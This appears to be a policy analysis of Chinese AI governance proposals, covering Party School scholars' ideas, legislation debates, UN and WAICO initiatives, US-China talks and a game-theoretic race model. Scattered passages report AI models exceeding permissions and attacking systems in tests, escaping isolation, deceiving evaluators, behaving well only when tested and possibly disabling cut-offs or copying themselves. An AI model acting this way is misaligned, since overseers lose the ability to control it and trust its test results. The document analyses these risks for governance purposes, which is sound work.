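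He also argues that an AI will be deterred from escaping control if it "knows" that doing so means its own destruction (失控即自毁). But a system that can foresee its destruction has just as much reason to disable the cut-off as to stay under control, and will probably do whichever is easier.

A cut-off that the AI can't reach is therefore more useful than the threat. Nobody has to understand the system to use it, and it suits a power grid because the switches are physical and in known places. It would do much less against software that had already copied itself onto computers elsewhere. The worldwide freeze is meant for dangers that cross borders, but it would work only if the authorities knew where the copies were.

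Weng's last proposal comes from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, in which "Wallfacers" make secret plans in their heads because an alien enemy can observe everything else. He suggests that people in a few critical fields should live entirely apart from AI, so that it can never learn how they think and humanity keeps a last "weapon" against it. He admits that this sounds like science fiction. A modest version would be quite practical for the grid. A team of dispatchers could regularly run it by hand, without the AI. But they would need to know the AI well enough to recognise when to take over, so they could not live entirely apart from it.

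## How AI should be governed inside China

Weng's audits, thresholds and cut-offs would need a basis in law, and China has no general law on AI. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. In late 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that the law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority. However, on 11 May 2026 the State Council promised faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. According to *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (Legal Daily, 2026), the legislature's Standing Committee asked for prompt research and drafting, with a debate to follow if circumstances allow.

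*Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (Li Shenglong, 2025), published in the Party periodical *Hongqi Wengao*, is the only article on AI by a member of the school's teaching staff that searches on this subject have found so far. Li writes as a professor in the school's economics department and also holds a post at Huaqiao University's School of Marxism. Li and Weng are the only two people at the school whose proposals can currently be examined, though a fuller search could well find more.

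### The rules China already has

Most of China's existing rules deal with harms AI already causes. The first two regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They require companies to evaluate the safety of their algorithms, but *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023. Since September 2025 companies have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

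*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Procuratorate Daily, 2026) gives examples of enforcement. In 2025 police punished a company that supplied training data for handling face scans without the required privacy assessment. The same year, prosecutors in Shanghai found a model that would draw soldiers with tattoos and cigarettes on request. A university team reported that hidden labels had cut the average time needed to trace a piece of fake news from 72 hours to 12. These powers are useful, but they mostly establish where data came from or who made a picture, and would be little help to an official trying to find out whether a new model could hack into a power company.

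### The Third Plenum's call for oversight

In July 2024, the Party gave a broader instruction at the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. In the plenum's decision, it told the state to establish 人工智能安全监管制度. The official English translation is "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan translates it more literally as "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The literal translation sounds more like a regulator with binding rules.

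The decision does not define AI safety, so Sheehan looks at where the clause appears. It is in the national security part, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological risks. The decision discusses AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, similar to industrial disasters or epidemics. This is a good inference, but it doesn't settle whether those threats include a machine that escapes human control. Official commentaries differed. An explainer issued with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a later article in *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

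Li Shenglong, a professor at the school, is its only scholar known to have interpreted the clause. Li quotes it, observes that AI keeps making unexpected breakthroughs, and warns that the technology could even spin out of control and turn against humanity. Li concludes from this that China should speed up comprehensive national legislation on AI. None of the school's other writing on the plenum is known to give loss of control as a reason for the oversight system. But Li's warning takes up only part of a sentence and doesn't explain how control might be lost. The problems that the article describes in detail are opaque algorithms, discrimination, leaked personal data and unclear liability.

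Economists elsewhere drew a different lesson from the plenum's clause, which is short enough to support both readings. Zhang Qizi and Li Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, argue in *我国建立人工智能安全监管制度的必要性及现实路径* (2025) that the oversight system is necessary for dealing with AI's risks and is also a first step that would release new sources of growth. Li Shenglong similarly argues that stable and transparent rules give companies the confidence to invest.

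### Li Shenglong's programme

Li's main complaint is that governance lags behind technology. Several ministries, local governments and companies each deal with part of the problem, so Li wants a national plan and a clear division of work among departments. A safety platform would study new risks and regularly publish guidance on preventing them. Companies and officials would get technical tools such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

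Li seems to want both a general AI law and separate rules. Li calls for comprehensive legislation, "specialized laws and regulations" on AI research, use and supervision, and separate standards for each industry. The specialized laws would cover transparency, explanation and liability. Li doesn't specify whether "comprehensive" means one statute or a complete set of them, which is the question Chinese lawyers are debating.

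Developers would have fairly light duties. They would set up independent ethics bodies, disclose ethical problems found during research, and accept the state's "unified guidance". A national ethics committee would carry out periodic reviews. Reviewers can spot software with a bad purpose, such as screening job applicants by ethnicity, but they are less likely to spot a dangerous ability that the developer neither intended nor noticed, because they depend largely on what the developer tells them.

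"Value alignment", another of Li's tools, usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, but in China it can also mean keeping its output politically correct. *Study Times* has printed at least one article that treats departure from Party values as the danger. In it, Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department and not a scholar of the school, called for stronger "value guidance over algorithms", according to *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025). The Chinese original has not been traced. Li doesn't define the term, and the difference matters because a model that passes every test of political values could still break into a server to finish its task.

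Li's programme also has large gaps. It doesn't grade systems by risk, require anyone to register or test a model before release, or plan for an emergency, though Li quotes Xi on the need for emergency response. All three ideas were common in Chinese policy writing by the end of 2026. Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026) report in *智能之治* that the national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

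The most complete official-sounding proposal is a December 2026 *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi academy and does not speak for the school. Zhang would impose safety requirements at every stage from research to retirement. High-risk uses would need safety assessments, tests and, where the law requires it, permission to enter the market, while low-risk uses would face lighter rules. A "negative list" would set out what nobody may do. Departments would meet regularly to discuss risks, supervise companies jointly and hold emergency drills.

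The drills are a good idea, since a plan that nobody has practised may fail when it is needed. But Zhang Hongshi grades AI by its use rather than by model, which makes general-purpose systems hard to classify. The same model might write birthday cards and look for vulnerabilities in a bank's software. If only the second use counts as high-risk, the developer could release the model under the lighter rules and leave the customer to discover the problem.

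In *AI越界警示*, Hu Naying (2026), deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wants management graded by a model's abilities as well as its potential harm. Highly autonomous models would be tested independently before release. Developers would have to repeat the assessment after a major update, or after giving the model new tools or wider permissions. Changes in tools and permissions matter because a harmless chatbot can become dangerous when somebody connects it to a payment system, even if its weights haven't changed.

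### Which proposals would work on a system nobody understands

The table sorts the proposals by the kind of AI they are meant for, based on the dangers each author describes. Neither Li Shenglong nor Weng sorts them this way, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Proposal | Author | Main target | Would it work if overseers didn't understand the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy rules | Li Shenglong | Present harms | Yes, because they restrict the data |
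| Ethics review | Li Shenglong | Present harms | Only for the purpose the developer declares |
| Transparency and explanation laws | Li Shenglong | Present harms | No |
| Clear liability | Both | Present harms | Only after the harm |
| Audits that trace each decision | Weng | Present harms | No |
| Red-teaming and other tests | Li Shenglong | General-purpose models | Partly |
| Value alignment | Li Shenglong | General-purpose models | Nobody could be sure it had worked |
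| Safety thresholds | Weng | AI beyond human ability | No, without a test that doesn't depend on understanding |
| Physical cut-off and offline backup | Weng | AI beyond human ability | Yes, if the AI can't reach the cut-off |
| Freeze on similar systems | Weng | AI beyond human ability | Yes, if the authorities can find every copy |

Three of the ten proposals (the data rules, the cut-off and the freeze) would work on a system its overseers don't understand. The data rules would do nothing to stop a dangerous machine. The cut-off and the freeze, both proposed by Weng, could help, but they come with serious conditions. Li Shenglong's proposals mainly address present harms, which is reasonable for an article about governing an industry, but it means they offer almost no protection against the loss of control that Li mentions.

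Testing is the most promising of the partial answers, because a tester can record that a model attacked a server without knowing why it did. Hu Naying reports that CAICT has reproduced such behaviour, with some leading models exceeding their permissions and attacking real systems under certain test conditions. But a test only shows how a model behaves while it is being tested, so good behaviour proves very little if the model can detect the test.

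Hu Naying also recommends protection that works independently of the model. In Hu's example, telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting it, because disconnection works even if the model disobeys, provided it has no other way to get online. Similar measures include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and requiring a person to confirm any operation that involves money, important data or factory equipment. A person who can't follow the agent's reasoning can still refuse a transfer of ten million yuan. But human confirmation offers less protection as the decisions become more technical, because the person may have no good reason to approve or refuse.

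### Strict rules now or later

Chinese lawyers disagree about how soon the state should write strict general rules. In the opening note to a 2024 expert symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, the editor wrote that support for faster AI legislation was the mainstream academic view, but that the legislation's aims, structure and detailed rules were still in dispute. None of the listed contributors came from the Central Party School.

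The case for acting early rests on the Collingridge dilemma. The state can easily change a technology's direction early on, before it knows the risks. By the time the risks are clear, companies have built factories and customers rely on the product, so changing course is hard. Procuratorate Daily found several experts citing the dilemma independently. The argument is especially strong for advanced AI, because some mistakes could be impossible to correct. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou thinks existing rules are fragmented, rank too low in the legal system and don't make clear who has authority.

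Li Shenglong also favors early regulation, but for milder reasons. Li wants the rules issued "in a timely manner" and argues that they would help companies as well as protect the public. Li also wants "developmental" supervision that stays open and inclusive. Some of these aims could conflict in practice, and Li doesn't say in the article which should take priority.

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes the best argument for waiting. Zhi argues that AI in a hospital and AI in a video game have so little in common that a law covering both may contain only empty principles. Zhi would first write narrow rules for problems that have already appeared, let courts and local governments experiment, and combine the results in a general law once conditions are right. China has already used narrow rules to deal with deepfakes and the misuse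 of face recognition. Zhi thinks the most urgent work now is to remove legal obstacles to AI, such as unclear ownership of data.

A June 2026 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配*, adds that people who want early, strict and complete regulation tend to treat every risk as if it were arriving at once. They overlook differences between technologies, their stages of development and their uses. The article calls the result regulation by "risk anxiety". This is a fair criticism of a law that is little more than a list of fears, but a weaker one of a narrow rule for one serious danger, such as a requirement to keep the most capable models off the open internet during tests.

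Zhi's first condition for a general law is that lawmakers understand how AI develops. Waiting for that understanding is sensible for face recognition, where people can learn from small failures. It makes much less sense for a system more capable than its overseers, because the first failure could be very large and lawmakers might understand the system only afterwards, if at all.

Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, says in the same interview that a general law should mainly set out which questions matter and who has the authority to decide them, leaving room for industry to experiment. This would avoid part of the dispute, since lawmakers could write such a law without knowing what AI will look like in ten years. For example, it might name the body that must receive reports of serious incidents and leave technical standards to rules that officials can revise every few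 months.

The government seems to be moving toward a similar compromise. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (Phoenix's AI research institute, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. In return they would get transition periods and sandboxes for testing new products under supervision.

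### A power to halt development

Phoenix calls this package a "safety valve", though none of the measures it reports would let the state stop a dangerous project. In a 2025 essay, Zhou cites leading scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He proposes that, once China has a comprehensive AI law, the State Council should also get explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Zhou calls this power a "safety valve" too. Suspensions would be temporary and subject to strict conditions.

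No known scholar at the school favours such a power, or a limit on how capable AI may become. Li Shenglong proposes neither and wants more support for advanced chips and basic software. Weng's freeze comes closest, but it would switch off certain functions in existing systems after someone had found an extreme risk. Zhou's power could stop a system before it was finished, which matters if the danger begins during training or testing, as it did in the incidents of 2026.

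Politics may explain some of the difference. Sheehan quotes a long-standing Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and anyone who proposes a halt has to answer it. Zhou responds by keeping the power to order a halt narrow and temporary. He also wants AI law to prevent public and private bodies from using the technology to expand their power improperly, which gives him a separate reason to insist on strict conditions.

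The Party could presumably stop a Chinese laboratory without a new statute. A written power would still help, because officials would know in advance who decides, on what evidence and for how long. Laboratories would also have some protection against better-connected rivals.

The difficulty is deciding who has to provide the evidence. If the State Council has to prove that a system is dangerous, it may never be able to stop one that nobody understands. Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe would let it stop such systems, but today's large models might all fail that test. Lawmakers would then have to apply the requirement only above some level of ability, which in practice would turn the power to halt into a limit on capability.

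A third option is to base pauses on how a model behaves. The law could require a pause whenever a model attacks a real system without permission in an independent test, lasting until the developer has fixed the cause and the model has passed a new test. Officials could apply this rule without understanding how the model works, and CAICT already runs tests of roughly the right kind. The rule would still miss a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

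## Competition with the United States and international rules

A Chinese law that paused dangerous models would stop Chinese laboratories but not American ones. Anyone in China who proposes strict limits therefore needs a view on what other countries should do, because critics can always object that the limits would hold back only China.

Besides Weng and Li Shenglong, one other writer at the school, Wang Yukai, deals with AI governance, focusing on its international side. *全球AI治理面临的共同议题及应对策略* (Wang, 2026) surveys the problems that countries share in governing AI and China's response to them. Wang lists the school as first affiliation, followed by a national expert committee on digital policy. The article appeared in the journal of Tianjin's Party school. Its abstract gives Wang's conclusions but omits most of the reasoning.

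The school's specialists in international strategy may well have written about AI and rivalry between states, but nothing by them on the subject has turned up. Searches for two likely authors, Fan Jishe and Wu Zhicheng, found no text on AI, and no search reached the archive of *Study Times*.

### What the race is about

An AI "race" can mean very different things. In a race to AGI or superintelligence, whoever builds it first wins, so a government should fund a few leading laboratories heavily and guard their secrets. A race in applications is about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, where a model six months behind the best may work well enough. Countries can also compete over rules. If most of the world adopts one country's safety tests and technical standards, that country's companies have an advantage even when their models are not the best.

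Wang Yukai's abstract lists "fierce competition over international rules" among the world's common problems, along with the widening digital divide, opaque algorithms, weak laws and poor coordination. It does not mention the United States, AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Wang also credits AI with "productivity dividends", and Li Shenglong wants more state support for chips and basic software. On this limited evidence, the school's writers seem worried about China's place in the AI economy and its influence over the rules, not about who reaches superintelligence first. Wang's full article could easily change this conclusion.

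Researchers elsewhere in China write about the United States more openly. Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a national security think tank, argued in late 2025 that Washington sees China's rise as a "tech war", much as it once saw the Soviet Union and Japan. According to AI Safety in China, Li Yan also warns that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other, and that a confrontation could then escalate out of control if they have no good way to manage a crisis. A race to superintelligence can be dangerous even if only one side believes it is happening, because that side might see its rival building enormous data centres, wrongly conclude that a decisive breakthrough is weeks away, and sabotage them.

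Chinese companies could be racing towards AGI while Party theorists write about standards. Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the heads of leading laboratories in China and the United States now discuss AGI in public. Xiao cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu in China, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for immediate action on the risks as AGI gets closer.

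*Study Times* has printed at least one article about a narrower race, between AI-enabled cyberattacks and the defences against them. Han Honggui, an outside contributor and computer scientist at Beijing University of Technology, wrote it. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, Han argues that malicious software can now rewrite itself to evade defences that look for known patterns, and that one breached computer can set off a chain of others. Han proposes AI that predicts attacks and keeps learning. The newsletter notes that the proposals focus on better defence rather than on curbing misuse. An official who thinks of AI mainly in these terms will probably see a slowdown as a kind of disarmament.

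### The case for international rules

Official Chinese writing calls for the United Nations to be the main place where countries agree on rules for AI. Chen Zhimin (2026), who has no known post at the Central Party School, makes the case in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, a *People's Daily* article. Chen argues that no country can deal with AI's effects alone because they cross borders, and that existing international bodies are fragmented and too weak. In Chen's view, the UN is the most representative organisation available, and working through it lets developing countries help set the agenda and the rules. China has accordingly backed two new UN bodies, an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

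According to AI Safety in China, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same meeting that AI must stay under human control at all times. He asked the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to work together against terrorist misuse of AI.

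The argument about developing countries is mostly about access. Wang Gaoyang, a political scientist at Zhengzhou University, points out in *为完善全球人工智能治理贡献中国智慧* (*Guangming Daily*, 2026) that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. In his Shanghai speech, Xi likewise asked how everyone can benefit when the gap keeps growing. Chen Bohui, who heads a digital economy institute in Singapore, told Xinhua that international governance may create a new inequality if it only controls risk and does nothing to help poorer countries build their own capacity. Chen also argued that countries able to develop and govern AI themselves would make the whole system safer.

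This is a good case for giving everyone a say in how AI is used, but a less convincing plan for preventing loss of control, because only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models. A UN panel can publish evidence about a dangerous model, as it did in September, but it needs the government's permission to enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Broad membership still has some value, since a system that escapes its operators could damage countries that had no part in building it, and those countries have good reason to press the United States and China about the risk.

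Opposition to technology blockades is the last part of the official case. Wang Gaoyang warns against two mistakes. One is to put a country's own security above everyone else's and "用技术脱钩替代技术治理" (replace technology governance with technological decoupling). The other is to let innovation go ahead first and repair the damage later, which turns a public risk into a burden on society. Wang Gaoyang does not attribute either mistake to a particular country, but the first fits American limits on chip sales to China and the second fits American reluctance to regulate.

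The two complaints conflict slightly. If advanced AI is dangerous and a shortage of chips slows its development, a blockade might delay the danger, whatever its motive. The best reply is that a blockade slows only one competitor. It also gives China a reason to build a separate supply of chips that nobody outside can monitor, and makes Chinese laboratories less willing to share test results with the people trying to hold them back. Wang Gaoyang doesn't try to answer the empirical question of which effect is larger.

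### The Global AI Governance Initiative

In October 2023, China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative at a summit on the Belt and Road, its programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan treat the initiative as a sign of China's commitment to safe AI. The initiative is a non-binding statement of principles. It states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers that hold other countries back, and supports discussing an international AI institution at the UN. It also calls for risk-based testing and for AI to stay under human control.

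A government could use the principles of human control and an equal right to develop to support a joint slowdown or to oppose one. Human control may require a pause if nobody can control the next generation of models. But a pause that froze the current ranking would leave the United States ahead and most of the world with very little, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop. China could accept both principles only if a slowdown applied to the leading countries and allowed everyone else to catch up to an agreed level.

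In an abstract that doesn't name the Initiative, Wang Yukai credits China with improving rules and standards, coordinating technology and making AI capacity more widely available. Wang also credits China with helping to build a "fair, open, inclusive, and secure" system, and the first three of those adjectives are about access and participation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Initiative now has an institution, at least formally, in the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government proposed it on 26 July 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China Daily listed the organisation's first aim as deeper cooperation on innovation, including by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. That autumn the plan still had no timetable, leadership or structure. A year later, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries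 signed the founding agreement.

The organisation's founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Indonesia, and no Western country joined, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. The Decoder describes the organisation as China's clearest attempt yet to build a parallel system of governance outside Western influence. Chen Zhimin describes it as a complement to the UN, open to every state and bound by the principles of the UN Charter.

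Both descriptions could be right. The organisation is meant to align members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. A statement from the chair of the Shanghai meeting also calls for countries to recognise one another's standards to reduce the cost of cooperation. If Indonesia and Brazil agreed to accept the same safety certificate, a Chinese company that had already passed the test could sell in both countries, while an American company would have to take it separately or persuade them to accept a different one. China would then gain an advantage in the competition over rules without any member breaking with the UN. Chen also lists Chinese AI cooperation centres for the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and Southeast Asia, with others planned for Arab, African and Latin American states.

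The organisation looks much less useful against loss of control. Its reported tasks do not include inspecting laboratories, limiting training or ordering a pause. Joint research and common standards might eventually produce good tests for dangerous behaviour, and members could then refuse to buy models that fail them. That would put some pressure on developers, but it would come too late to prevent problems during training or testing. The United States, where the incidents of 2026 began, is also not a member.

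### A shared danger or an American one

No known text by a scholar of the school blames loss of control on the United States or calls it a danger that China and the United States share. Li Shenglong cites the possibility of AI turning against humanity as a reason for Chinese legislation. The worst cases Weng describes could begin in any country.

Commentators outside the school blame the United States or describe a danger shared by all countries, and some do both in one article. Zhong, on *Qiushi*'s website, blamed America's market-led policy. AI Safety in China reports that Li Yan, although very critical of Washington, names loss of control over self-learning systems as one of two dangers facing the whole world. The two positions are compatible, because an American company could cause an accident that harms everyone, but they lead to different policies. China need only criticise American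 regulation and wait if careless regulation there is the whole problem, but if any country's laboratory could lose control of a model, China has to examine its own laboratories and has something to discuss with Washington.

In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng Youde (2026), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, makes the fullest case for discussing it. Zheng accepts that the incidents of 2026 have made loss of control something people can observe and test. But Zheng thinks the American companies may be using the language of safety partly to strengthen their own position, because their leaders warn about AI while continuing to build more powerful models.

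That suspicion is reasonable but proves little. A company that sincerely feared the technology might also keep building it while asking for rules that bind everyone, because it would lose customers and staff to its rivals if it stopped alone. Governments are in much the same position.

### The talks between Beijing and Washington

The available sources record one official round of talks on AI between the two governments. According to Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, they met in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. There was no follow-up for two years. When Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, he spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but the American side did not acknowledge that AI had come up.

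Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) also records the agreement. The talks had not begun by early September, when Xiao Qian urged both sides to move quickly. Xiao doesn't expect dialogue to end the rivalry. The dialogue's aims are to manage common risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis.

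Zheng collects more specific ideas, most of them American. Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants each country to improve its own testing and accident response first, then explain its methods to the other. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, and colleagues propose a hotline for urgent AI safety problems and working groups of officials, companies and researchers. The two countries would also share research on controlling models wherever the gain in safety clearly outweighs the risk of spreading dangerous abilities. Zheng adds that China's new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 could be a starting point for the talks. It covers models that take resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive their evaluators or break out of isolation, so officials could compare how each side tests for the same behaviour.

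The hotline is probably the most valuable of these, because it would help even governments that distrust each other. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's network by accident, Beijing could easily mistake it for an attack. A quick call might prevent the misjudgement that Li Yan fears, provided that Washington knew about the intrusion and was willing to admit it. Australia waited months to learn of the access to its own systems.

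Searches for comments by the school's scholars on the 2026 talks found none, though without *Study Times* that doesn't establish that they kept quiet.

### Falling behind or losing control

In September 2026, slowing AI development became a subject of public debate in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, independent oversight and a global consensus. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that the pace of frontier AI needed some adjustment. Trump rejected a slowdown, insisting that America must stay ahead. According to Zheng, Trump thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for hyping things that would not happen.

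Zheng doesn't want a general pause either, and distinguishes what has happened from what might happen and what governments should do. Models have broken out of tests, but it remains uncertain whether they would do so in ordinary use and how much harm would follow. Zheng therefore argues that a few cases under special conditions can't justify suspending all research and use. Delay could also mean forgoing economic gains. Zheng cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises global output by 12–13% by 2040 if countries close their digital gaps and adopt suitable policies.

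The distinction is helpful, but Zheng's conclusion rejects much more than Amodei asked for. Hospitals and factories could still use the models they already have if work on the most advanced ones slowed. A year's delay would postpone later gains without cancelling them, although people who needed a new drug in the meantime would suffer.

Nobody has yet searched for the school's scholars' responses to these American calls, so their reaction is unknown. Their other writing only hints at which danger they would put first. Wang Yukai repeats the principle of balancing development and security, without ranking either first. Li Shenglong calls for both stronger chips and faster legislation. Weng comes closest to putting control first. The worldwide freeze he proposes is an emergency measure, not a slowdown, and would need foreign governments to cooperate. It would also be hard to carry out because,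 by Wang Gaoyang's count, people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times.

The two fears don't have to conflict. Suppose that each country would lose 100 units in a disaster caused by uncontrolled AI. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both countries race, 6% if one does and 2% if neither does. A country also loses 5 units if it falls behind and gains 3 if it is ahead. With these invented numbers, China's expected losses are as follows.

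| | The United States races | The United States slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **China races** | 10 | 3 |
| **China slows down** | 11 | 2 |

China and the United States each do best to race if the other races and to slow down if the other slows down. A Chinese official who believes this could reject a slowdown by China alone, quote the Party's saying about the danger of failing to develop, and still sign a joint agreement to slow down.

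The result depends on the numbers. If being ahead were worth 5 units instead of 3, China would lose only 1 unit by racing against a slower rival, so it would race whatever the United States did. An agreement would then hold only if each country faced some penalty for cheating. If the chances of disaster were a tenth as large, racing would again be the better choice in every case, and a joint slowdown would leave each side less than 1 unit better off than a race would. An official who accepts CAICT's view that loss of control is unlikely in the near term would see little point in negotiating.

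Even officials who wanted an agreement would have to check that the other side was keeping it. Zheng would exclude model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data from any cooperation. Those exclusions are sensible for a hotline or an exchange of test methods, but in a joint slowdown they would leave inspectors to rely mostly on outside measurements, such as a data centre's chip count and electricity use. These might reveal a huge training run, but they would miss a laboratory that had found a way to make better models with its existing computers.
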